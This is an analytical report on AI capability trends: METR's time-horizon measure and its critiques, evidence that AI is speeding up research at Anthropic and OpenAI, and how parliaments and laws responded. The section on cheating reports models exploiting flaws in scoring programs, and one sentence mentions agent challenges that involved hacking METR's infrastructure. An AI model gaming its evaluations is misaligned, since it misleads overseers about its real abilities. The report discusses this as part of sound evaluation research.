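The term b is the base model's ability, and r is the contribution of reasoning, which is counted only for models trained to reason. Each follows its own S-curve. The fitted inflection points were 21 November 2024 for base models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The forecast stayed close to METR's exponential curve until about July 2026 and then flattened.

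METR's original seven-month trend would have reached six or seven hours by that July. The forecast assumed that the reasoning factor could at most double after its inflection point and that base models would be well into their own slowdown, so it allowed for little more than about 15 hours. In November 2026, METR found that recent models can finish tasks that take people about a working week, which is far above that limit. METR used different and longer tasks for this measurement, but its estimates of how long the tasks take people would have to be several times too high for the forecast plateau to hold.

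Ge and colleagues called their model a plausible alternative to METR's line, not a rebuttal. They acknowledged that it had more parameters and that they had tested it only on the data used to fit it. Their argument is more durable than the model's dates. They prove that if ability is the product of several technologies, each on an S-curve, its growth rate drops every time one of them matures. With three equally important technologies, growth slows to two thirds of its original rate, then to one third, and then stops. Growth would look steadily exponential only while new technologies kept arriving. Reasoning was one such technology, and a line fitted to past horizons cannot predict when the next will arrive.

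Others have found that faster growth also fits METR's data. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses item response theory, a method from exam marking that estimates the difficulty of every task and the ability of every model together. The straight line gave a doubling time of 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1), almost the same as METR's estimate. But an accelerating curve, a power law and a curve with a ceiling fitted the data about equally well. These are the dates when each predicts that models will reach two very long horizons at 50% success.

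| Shape of the trend | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (exponential growth) | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Quadratic (accelerating) | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Curve with a ceiling | almost never | almost never |

The power law could have curved in either direction, and when fitted to the data it curved towards acceleration. Still, a planner who picks one of these shapes is relying mostly on prior belief. METR gives a similar warning about a forecast by the AI Futures Project, where changing the one parameter that sets how quickly doubling times shrink or grow can move the arrival of an AI that automates coding from 2028 to 2050.

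### Human times, corrections and cheating

METR has published many of the criticisms itself. In a January 2026 note for METR, one of the main researchers behind the measure wrote that they had "no idea" whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5. The 95% interval on the original tasks ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Narrowing that interval would require more tasks, since running the models more often on the same ones would help little. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of cases a model passed every attempt at a task or failed every one, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent.

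The human completion times are a weak point. Few of the longest tasks have measured times, and across the whole suite 29% of tasks have an expert's estimate in place of a usable measurement. These estimates can be badly wrong. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* points out that METR's data give 18 hours for the easy version of the contributor's task and 10 hours for the hard version. In the comments on the trajectories post, a statistician who works with METR recalled hearing that, for some tasks with both an estimate and a measured time, only about 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time.

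Even the measured times depend on how failed human attempts are treated. METR ignores them, because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. ErnestScribbler took them into account and got horizons 28% to 47% longer. A systematic error in the times as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

Horizons at 80% success are even less settled. The trajectories post estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's at 0.8 minutes, while METR had reported about 15. The post attributed the gap to METR ignoring variation in difficulty between tasks of equal length. METR's researchers replied that the curve already reflects this variation because it is fitted to easy and hard tasks alike, and the post's author withdrew that part of the criticism. The statistician's version of the model gave recent AI models 80% horizons about twice as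 long as METR's. One likely reason for the disagreement is that the post treated errors in the estimated human times as real differences in difficulty. Anyone who needs reliable performance, rather than 50% success, therefore has reason to be especially wary of the published figure.

In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in regularization, a setting that keeps a fitted curve from following the data too closely. The correction reduced the estimated 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of older models by less. METR noted that modeling choices like this matter more as models fail fewer of the test tasks.

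Cheating is harder to correct for. A run that exploits a flaw in the scoring program looks like a success, so METR has reviewers check for it. When METR revised its task suite in January, it removed or changed tasks mostly because they had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or an easy way to cheat. A model can also get an unfair advantage without breaking any rule. *How to game the METR plot* observes that the original data had only 14 samples between one and four hours, the range that mattered for most of 2025, so each sample was worth seven percentage points in that range. The topics of those samples were also public, so a company could train its models on similar problems, perhaps without intending to.

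A commenter replied that the trend is based on six years of models and on similar trends in other data. This is good support for the long-run doubling time but weaker support for the claim that growth sped up in 2025 and 2026, which depends on the newest models and the few tasks that still challenge them.

### Tasks that need judgment

Nearly everything on METR's chart up to 2026 came from tasks that a program can mark. Such tasks are also ideal for training, because a company can set its model millions of them and reward it for each correct answer. A benchmark made of them therefore tests the kind of work that models practise most. METR accepts this in its January note. To avoid overstating real-world ability, METR would have to build more realistic exercises than the AI companies do, which is hard for a small nonprofit.

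The tasks also leave out much of what makes ordinary work difficult. They are self-contained and clearly defined, and require no knowledge of a particular project or its people. Most human projects that take months involve working with others, but no task in METR's suite requires the AI to go back and forth with a person. When METR applied the same method to a different kind of work, using a computer by sight, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software.

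A METR researcher responds that the time horizon was never meant to show which jobs people can hand over to AI. Some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, and an AI that needs help half as often may need more help each time, because its failures are more complicated. The researcher still defends using the measure to compare AI with people on software and research tasks and to estimate the long-run rate of improvement.

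METR has since tried to test judgment directly. For its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), it gave agents eight open-ended challenges, ranging from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to imitate sunlight. Agents did much worse where they needed strategic judgment, stealth or an understanding of an adversary. Yet on MirrorCode, a benchmark that requires recreating a complex program without seeing its source code, they could do work that would take a person weeks.

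The November update by Kinniment and colleagues included judgment tasks related to AI research. In one, models designed new evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These failures are a serious problem for the view that AI will soon take over research, because deciding what to test is a large part of research.

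But the models are improving at designing evaluations too. METR rated newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and those of a year earlier "clearly below the bar". The newer rating is hard to reconcile with the finding that none of the designs was useful, unless a design can pass the bar without being good enough for METR to use. Two verbal ratings are also not enough to calculate a doubling time. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on this kind of work to remain difficult to establish, so the best-measured trend may continue to describe the tasks on which AI is strongest.

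### Which faults could change the doubling time

Even large errors in the horizons can leave the trend almost unchanged. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* gives an extreme example, measuring horizons by where an AI's success curve crosses the human one. If well-motivated people could do twice as well on METR's longest tasks, the horizon of Opus 4.5 would fall to 35.9 minutes, but the estimated date of human-level performance would move only from early to late 2026.

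To change the slope, an error must affect recent models differently from old ones.

| Fault | Effect on the horizons | Effect on the doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Human times all wrong by the same factor | All move together | None |
| Failed human attempts left out | About 22–32% too short | Under 10% |
| Regularization mistake | Recent models up to 25% too long | Made it up to about 5% too short for the period since GPT-4 |
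| Change of task set in January 2026 | Old models down, recent ones up | Fell from 165 to 131 days |
| Wrong times for the longest tasks only | Mostly recent models | Small over many years, large over one |
| Cheating, or training on similar tasks | Too long where it happens | Too short if newer models do it more |

METR argues that errors in its figures for how long tasks take humans would have little effect on the doubling time, because its tasks span roughly a 10,000-fold range of lengths, or about 13 doublings. If the error grew steadily across that range to a factor of two for the longest tasks, the doubling time would change by only about 8%. But METR's Tom Cunningham has pointed out that most of the longer tasks lack measured human times, and an error confined to them would mainly distort the recent acceleration.

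If people needed only half as long for those tasks as METR thinks, the horizon of Opus 4.6 would fall from about 12 hours to about six, while those of early models would hardly change. Measured from GPT-4 in March 2023, the doubling time would rise from about 4.5 months to 5.2. Measured from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out less than a year before Opus 4.6, it would rise from 3.2 months to 4.4, and most of the apparent speed-up would disappear.

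METR's chart could also understate how fast AI is improving. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the hardest tasks to its most skilled people. If it did, those tasks would take an ordinary professional longer than METR's times indicate, and the true growth would be steeper.

Including messy, real-world work lowers the trend line at the very least, and it may also change the slope. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's measurements with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Much of that gap could come from harder tasks and different ways of estimating how long tasks take people, which need not affect the rate of growth. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much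 more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolated. Four months of data from one company can't establish a trend, but if the difference persists, the doubling time from METR's chart will be too short for planning around real work.

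## Evidence from inside the laboratories that AI is speeding up AI research

Anyone who extends a trend line fitted to past models assumes that whatever drives progress will keep growing at its old rate. The assumption fails if the models do part of the research, because each improvement then brings the next one sooner. If a time horizon doubles every four months, it grows 8-fold in one year and 64-fold in two. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the last, starting from four months, it grows about 10-fold in the first year and more than 400-fold over two. The first-year difference is well within METR's measurement error, so the public charts would show the change too late for anyone planning two years ahead. Evidence from inside the companies might show it sooner.

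### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence of this kind is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. From 12 August to 29 October, METR had the equivalent of two to three people working full time at Anthropic. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Their data extended past the last public launch because they had scores for unreleased models and knew when most employees got access to them, but they did not try out those models themselves.

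The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. An earlier estimate, in the documentation for one of Anthropic's Haiku models, was about 1.7. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes the higher estimate to the newer internal models.

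News reports and commentaries give several different ranges for METR's result. METR published all of them, but they describe different things.

| Speed relative to the earlier period | What the figure describes |
|---|---|
| 1.9 | Main analysis of AECI scores |
| 1.5 to 2.8 | 95% confidence interval for that analysis |
| 1.1 to 2.9 | Estimates under other analysis choices |
| 1.4 | Estimate when the analysis includes other developers' models |
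| About 2 | METR's overall judgment, from all the evidence |
| 1.3 or 3 | Values that would not have surprised METR |

The range of 1.3 to 3 is a judgment that draws partly on evidence METR could not publish, although Mowshowitz presents it as a confidence interval. The actual confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8, is too narrow for planning because, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score and not the uncertainty from the choice of models. The range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes from changing assumptions such as how task difficulty is distributed, and METR found that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. The news agency AP (2026) also described the baseline imprecisely, comparing Anthropic's pace with that of "a year ago", whereas METR's comparison period is 19 months long.

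These differences matter a great deal when extrapolated. An ability that doubles every six months grows 16-fold in two years. If progress were 1.1 times as fast, the ability would grow 21-fold in that time. It would grow 49-fold at 1.4 times the speed, about 190-fold at 1.9 times and about 3,100-fold at 2.9 times.

METR offers two explanations for the fall to 1.4. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, in which case the true acceleration is smaller than 1.9. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make Anthropic's models look worse than they are. No published evidence settles which explanation is right.

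METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%, though other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. The main estimate is that Anthropic is moving at 1.9 times its old pace. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI, and AI would multiply that by about 1.6, a good deal less than the doubling in the headlines. Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and now try far more of them. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

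Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said the confidential details could help its competitors move faster. METR wrote that the public has to rely on METR's judgment more than would be ideal. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. It disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and it had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. Not everyone on the team agreed with the twofold estimate.

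There is still some reason to take METR's judgment seriously, because it saw figures that Anthropic did not publish. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version of that report, it put its central estimate just below two and added that exceeding two seemed plausible. Readers of the public version could not tell that the estimate was so close. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, according to Brinsa.

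### How much faster would researchers have to work?

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that.

Her argument treats a model's capability as the product of its training compute and the efficiency of its algorithms. Since the two multiply, their growth rates add. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, all the extra speed has to come from algorithms. Write s for the speed-up of overall progress and r for compute's earlier contribution to growth divided by that of algorithms. Algorithmic progress then has to speed up by

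a = 1 + (s − 1)(1 + r)

To double overall progress, algorithmic progress must speed up 2.5-fold if compute used to contribute half as much as algorithms, or threefold if the two contributed equally. Cotra also gets 2.5 to 3, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and computing power for experiments. Cotra uses a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard tool in economics for combining two inputs, and gives them equal weight:

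a = L^½ × E^½

L is the speed-up in labour, E is the speed-up in the supply of compute for experiments, and a is the speed-up in algorithmic progress. If E stays at 1, then L = a², so a two- to threefold speed-up in algorithmic progress requires four to nine times the labour.

Cotra then raises her estimate to account for diminishing returns. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, while the company keeps hiring at roughly the old rate, so AI has to help more and more just to hold the new pace. She thinks that after several months the necessary speed-up might be about tenfold, as if everyone at Anthropic had ten days for each day that passed outside, though she calls the number very uncertain.

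The result depends heavily on the speed-up she starts from. The following table applies the same two steps to other starting speed-ups, assuming that compute's earlier contribution was between half as large as that of algorithms and equally large. The table leaves out diminishing returns.

| Overall speed-up due to AI | Speed-up of algorithmic progress | Speed-up of research labour |
|---|---|---|
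| 1.3 | 1.5–1.6 | 2.1–2.6 |
| 1.4 | 1.6–1.8 | 2.6–3.2 |
| 1.6 | 1.9–2.2 | 3.6–4.8 |
| 2 | 2.5–3 | 6–9 |
| 3 | 4–5 | 16–25 |

If AI is responsible for only 80% of METR's central estimate, the 1.6 row applies and researchers work about four times as fast, before any allowance for diminishing returns. That is still a large change in how a company works, but it is far less than a tenfold speedup.

The equal weighting of labour and compute matters just as much. For a 2.5-fold speed-up in algorithms, giving labour a weight of 0.7 instead of 0.5 lowers the required labour speed-up from about 6 to under 4, while a weight of 0.3 raises it to 21. The Cobb-Douglas form also assumes that enough labour can always make up for a shortage of compute. If researchers are mostly waiting for experiments to run, no amount of extra labour would double progress. In that case, a reader who thinks a tenfold speed-up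 is absurd could conclude that AI didn't cause most of the acceleration.

Cotra notes that 10 is close to the figure of about 12 that Anthropic's staff report informally. This agreement is weak evidence, because the 12 is an average from Slack polls in which people voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a more formal survey from March 2026, in which the median respondent among 130 research staff said they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that AI was as useful as having everyone work at four times their normal speed on everything, including meetings.

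Controlled trials would give better evidence than surveys, but they have become hard to run. METR (2026) began one in August 2025 and concluded that its results were unreliable, mainly because more developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. The trial therefore tended to lose the developers AI helped most, so the measured speed-up was probably too small.

METR's Thomas Kwa tried to estimate the labour speed-up from code instead. Anthropic's engineers were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Assuming that coding used to take half of a researcher's time, Kwa calculates a speed-up of 8^½, or 2.8, from coding agents alone. He also treats each line as equal in value to one written before 2025. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions, and Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real gain in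 productivity.

Running Cotra's model forwards from 2.8 gives an overall speed-up of 1.3 to 1.5, which is near the bottom of METR's range and close to the 1.4 it gets with other developers' models included. For the labour speed-up to reach 10, AI would have to help a lot with work other than coding, or have improved greatly between the spring and October. Either is possible, because Anthropic has had several new internal models since then, but the public evidence supports three or four better than 10.

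### OpenAI's agents and their uneven success

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026), when its researchers gave agents tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed an estimated 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, puts the figure for the heaviest users at up to $23,000.

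The success rate doubled in seven months, which is fast, but it is still surprisingly low compared with METR's results. A 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours means a 50% time horizon of roughly that length or a little less, far below the working week in METR's November tests. OpenAI's agents work on real projects, so this looks like another case of AI doing worse on ordinary work than on benchmarks.

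The failures limit how much agents can speed up research. If agents did 46% of a researcher's work without taking any of the researcher's time, and were useless for the rest, the researcher would finish the work 1/(1 − 0.46), or about 1.9, times as fast. A tenfold speed-up would require agents to do 90% of the work. This rough calculation underestimates the gain in some ways, because a failed attempt can still be a useful start and agents succeed more often at short tasks. It overestimates the gain in other ways, because researchers choose which tasks to hand over and somebody has to check the results.

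Changes in what researchers delegate also make the trend hard to interpret. The rise from 23% to 46% understates how much the models improved if researchers gave agents harder work over time, and overstates it if they learned to avoid tasks where agents fail.

In the September instalment of *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It warned that overall progress would probably not keep up with measures such as code written and experiments run, because AI research has many potential bottlenecks. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

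### What Kaplan's figures add

Cotra's calculation depends on how much of past progress came from algorithms and how much from compute. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, and that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models with less compute than outsiders assumed. If so, r in Cotra's formula is small. If compute contributed a fifth as much as algorithms, doubling overall progress would take a 2.2-fold speed-up in algorithms, which would require a little under five times the labour.

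Kaplan also called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. This is consistent with what he said about algorithms, because researchers need compute for the experiments that lead to better ones. But it is also a reason to give labour less weight than Cotra does, which brings the required speed-up back up. His account therefore supports her general point that researchers must have sped up more than progress did, but it does little to narrow the estimate of their speed-up.

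He gives figures to support his point that reinforcement learning can raise capability scores while pretraining loss, the base model's prediction error, hardly changes. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, but their AECI scores were 130, 133 and 140. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 also had almost equal losses, about 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137.

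Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, expects AI to make algorithmic progress even faster. He thinks capabilities may accelerate as AI takes over more of this research, even if training runs do not become much larger, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

### Did Anthropic simply catch up?

The 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 came before agents were good enough to do much research, so a new training method can evidently speed up progress without AI's help. The best sceptical argument rests on this. nostalgebraist asks why anyone should attribute Anthropic's speed-up in late 2025 to AI assistance when OpenAI's models had a similar one in 2024 and nobody credited coding agents for it. Anthropic may just have got the same benefit from large-scale reasoning training a year later.

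Epoch AI's research on the earlier speed-up makes the idea plausible. On three measures of capability, Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then a trend two to three times as steep, while a fourth measure showed no acceleration. METR says an unusually slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could have inflated its estimate.

One reply is that the faster pace has lasted. Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone could reasonably be read as showing a single jump with Mythos Preview and no lasting change of slope, but says the internal models make that reading much harder to defend. But nostalgebraist's explanation also predicts a lasting change, since OpenAI's trend stayed steep after 2024. The lasting change therefore rules out a one-off jump but doesn't show that AI caused the new slope.

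Anthropic's newest internal model is harder to explain with the catch-up theory. Kaplan's charts include three models that Anthropic had in August, September and November 2026 and has not released. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) points out that the November model has both a much lower pretraining loss and a much higher capability score than Fable 5.2. Late-arriving reasoning training would raise the score without changing the pretraining loss. Something else is improving the base models, which could be AI-assisted research but could also be a larger training run.

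If AI assistance is the main cause, OpenAI should be speeding up again, because its researchers use agents heavily too. Its loss curve did steepen in February 2026, but METR found no matching break in the public capability indices. METR's 80% is therefore an informed opinion whose reasons are not public. Several people with access to the evidence found it persuasive, and it surprised people who follow the field closely. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, according to Mowshowitz. The public evidence alone makes it likely that AI is contributing substantially, but does not establish how much.

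### Whether the speed-up will feed on itself

A company that works twice as fast as before will not necessarily keep getting faster. For progress to keep accelerating, each gain in capability has to speed up research by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of new discoveries. In an extrapolation that the title of Cotra's post calls "naive", this feedback is strong enough to produce superintelligence within a year. Several forecasters shortened their timelines after METR's report.

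Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding is hard for outsiders to assess because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR also found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

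The main ability AI still lacks is judgment about what to work on. Anthropic's own tests show large gains when someone else sets the goal. In one test, models had to speed up the code that trains a small model. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Another test compared suggestions for the next step in a research session. The best model's suggestion was judged better than the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Because Anthropic had picked 129 moments when the researcher was about to take a wrong turn, and used another Claude model as the judge, the rise between models is more informative than the 64%.

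Anthropic replies that great ideas are rare in AI and that most progress comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it. If so, models could speed up research a great deal without good judgment of their own. The argument is reasonable for work on existing methods but weaker for reaching the next big change in method. The jump that reasoning models brought suggests that the trend depends heavily on such changes.

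Compute could be another limit. Some algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a method makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient, but makes a run with 100,000 times as much compute four times as efficient. A company that measured progress over years would credit the whole fourfold gain to its researchers, though much of it came from growing compute. Faster research without more compute would then achieve less than the company's past progress suggests.

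Davidson accepts the objection but expects the effect to be small, because companies probably measure their algorithms every few months, and compute doesn't grow much in that time. He is guessing how often they measure. He asks companies to publish the data that would settle the question, but Anthropic removed estimates of algorithmic progress, among other things, from METR's report.

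## Political attention since 2023: speech counts and the timetable of laws

AI progress sped up from about the end of 2024 on all three public measures. If faster progress makes politicians treat AI as more urgent, legislators should have paid more attention to it after that, and governments should have brought rules forward or made them stricter. Researchers' counts of speeches about AI in dozens of parliaments, together with the dates of laws, allow a rough check of both predictions.

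### AI in 33 parliaments

For *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected 1,514,950 speeches, excluding procedural remarks, from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They searched for terms related to AI, automation and algorithms in each parliament's languages and found 19,411 speeches. They then used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to identify the 5,317 that connected the technology to work, such as jobs, wages, skills or the monitoring of staff. A human coder who classified 538 speeches agreed with the model on 97.8% of them. A second coder agreed on 85.8% of 190 speeches chosen for their difficulty.

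AI came up in 1.06% of speeches in 2023 and 1.70% in the first four months of 2026. The share of those speeches that concerned work rose from 18.0% to 33.8%. Speeches about AI and work therefore rose from about 0.19% to 0.57% of all speeches, while other speeches mentioning AI rose from about 0.87% to 1.13%.

| Share of all speeches | 2023 | January–April 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and work | 0.19% | 0.57% | Tripled |
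| AI and anything else | 0.87% | 1.13% | Up about 30% |
| All AI speeches | 1.06% | 1.70% | Up 60% |

Work therefore accounts for 60% of the increase, although it was less than a fifth of the AI debate in 2023.

The totals in the last row come from the keyword search alone, so they include passing mentions and some speeches about older kinds of automation. This could hide some of the growth. If irrelevant speeches made up a constant 0.3% of the total, for example, the true rise would be 84%.

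AI is still a minor subject in parliaments, mentioned in 1.70% of speeches. *Supercharging Agenda Setting Research* (2026) sorts speeches from 28 European parliaments into 21 policy topics, such as macroeconomics. An even split would give each topic 4.8%, nearly three times AI's share. AI's share is also counted more loosely, since a speech about hospitals is included if it mentions AI once.

A 60% rise over about 32 months is growth of 19% a year. METR's time horizon, doubling every 4.3 months, would have grown more than 100-fold over the same period. Attention could not have grown that much, because it started at 1.06% of speeches and a hundredfold rise would take it past 100%. A fairer test is whether attention grew faster when progress sped up, but yearly averages are too coarse to show this.

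Taiwan and Singapore devoted the largest shares of speeches to AI and work. Both have an obvious economic interest in AI because Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips and Singapore has put AI adoption at the centre of its economic strategy. All 33 parliaments faced the same frontier models at about the same time, so the speed of progress can't by itself explain why some talked about AI much more than others. Chueri and Törnberg warn that parliaments differ in their procedures and transcripts, which makes the rankings uncertain.

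### What legislators said about AI and work

The share of speeches about work grew, as we would expect if commercial adoption were driving attention. Lost jobs and income made up 53.1% of what legislators said about threats. When they discussed opportunities, they talked mainly about competitiveness and innovation (37.8%) and about productivity, new jobs and labour shortages (34.9%).

But legislators were mostly talking about the future. Only 2.3% of the responses they proposed would compensate workers, for instance through unemployment insurance or shorter working hours. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that too few people may have lost out to AI so far for politics to organise around them. Worry about jobs that AI hasn't taken yet could come from watching the models improve or from headlines about mass unemployment, and the study's categories do not separate the two.

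The proposals don't suggest much alarm about speed. Measures to promote AI, such as investment, infrastructure and help for firms, made up 55.2% of the responses. Regulation and restriction made up 21.8%, and the largest topic within that was copyright and the protection of creative and media work. The closest thing to a concern about pace was the fear of falling behind faster-moving countries in the AI economy, which made up 14.8% of what legislators said about threats.

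The parties disagreed strongly about what AI means for workers. Radical-left parties called AI a threat in about nine in ten of their speeches that took a clear view, while right-wing parties, including the radical right, mentioned opportunities in roughly 80% to 86% of theirs. The parties differed much less in how often they raised the subject.

These percentages cover only speeches about work. In 2026 two thirds of AI speeches were about other subjects, which would normally include a model's ability to hack banks. Speeches on those other subjects became about 30% more common, so alarm about dangerous abilities may have grown somewhat, but it did not dominate parliamentary debate before May 2026.

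### The AI Index counts

The AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), has a longer series. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* shows that mentions of AI in the legislative proceedings of 75 countries rose from 1,557 in 2023 to 1,889 in 2024. These are the latest figures because the 2026 edition does not continue the count.

The 21.3% increase is close to the 19% a year in Chueri and Törnberg's data, but the raw totals are not comparable. Chueri and Törnberg found about 5,800 speeches a year in fewer than half as many countries, so the AI Index must use a much narrower count.

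Mentions had grown more than ninefold since 2016, or by about 32% a year. Growth in 2024 was therefore slower than usual, while the rate of capability gains on Ho and colleagues' index nearly doubled. This is weak evidence against the claim that faster AI progress drives political attention, since it covers only one year.

Legislators were also taking more interest in AI well before ChatGPT. The AI Index (2021) found that mentions of AI in the US congressional record more than tripled between the Congress of 2017–2018 and the next one. Legislatures worldwide passed more AI laws in 2022 than in any other year up to 2024, and ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, too late to have prompted many of them.

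Several US measures of political attention to AI rose sharply after ChatGPT's release and then levelled off. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) records 18 witnesses at congressional hearings on AI in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. State legislatures passed 49 AI laws in 2023, 131 in 2024 and 150 in 2025. The number of AI-related federal regulations rose from 25 in 2023 to 59 in 2024, then was 58 in 2025. These totals don't show whether policy is becoming stricter or looser, since the 58 regulations of 2025 include executive orders meant to remove rules.

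The 2025 edition opens by saying that AI's "advancing capabilities have captured policymakers' attention". It doesn't test this claim, and it later gives public awareness as a second likely reason for the increase in bills. The 2026 edition links the jump in witnesses to generative AI reaching the general public. ChatGPT's underlying model was only a modest advance, so that explanation has more to do with publicity and adoption than with the speed of progress.

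### Who set the agenda after ChatGPT

*Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024), an early study from Sweden, examined who was making the public arguments about AI. The search covered the opinion pages of leading newspapers from 2000 to October 2023 and found 318 articles that mentioned AI, 74 of which were mainly about it. The number of articles rose sharply from January 2023, just after ChatGPT's release.

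Academics wrote 31 of the 74 articles, people from companies wrote 15, and politicians wrote 14. No politician argued that AI posed a long-term risk, such as human extinction, and most of the politicians' articles made no central argument about risk. Bruinsma and colleagues see this as a break with Swedish tradition. When computers and robots were the issue in the 1980s and 1990s, voters tended to follow the parties' opinions.

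Some of these numbers depend on very few people. For example, one mathematician wrote four of the 11 articles about long-term risk. Newspaper editors also choose which articles to print, and the study did not examine whether politicians noticed them. Still, the debate grew quickly after a popular product appeared, which fits the publicity explanation better than a response to measured progress.

### Laws beside the capability trend

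The next table lists the main policy dates alongside what frontier models could do at the time. The time horizons are METR's 50% estimates on its January 2026 tasks.

| Date | Decision | Frontier at the time |
|---|---|---|
| October–November 2023 | US executive order on safe AI; first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England | GPT-4: 3.6 minutes |
| September 2024 | California's governor vetoes SB 1047, a bill to require safety testing | First reasoning models |
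| January 2025 | President Trump revokes the 2023 order | Best score on Humanity's Last Exam: 8% |
| September 2025 | California's governor signs SB 53 | GPT-5: 214 minutes |
| November–December 2025 | European Commission proposes delaying high-risk rules; Trump orders legal challenges to state AI laws | Claude Opus 4.5: 320 minutes |
| July 2026 | EU delay becomes law; Illinois's governor signs SB 315 | Above 16 hours, where METR's estimates become unreliable |
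| January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect | |

The first wave of political attention came between March and November 2023, when GPT-4's time horizon on METR's measure hardly changed. GPT-4 was a big improvement on earlier models, and governments may have needed eight months to respond to it. But they were also responding to public excitement about ChatGPT and to an open letter, signed by AI researchers and company executives, that called for a six-month pause. They could not have been reacting to METR's chart, which did not exist until March 2025.

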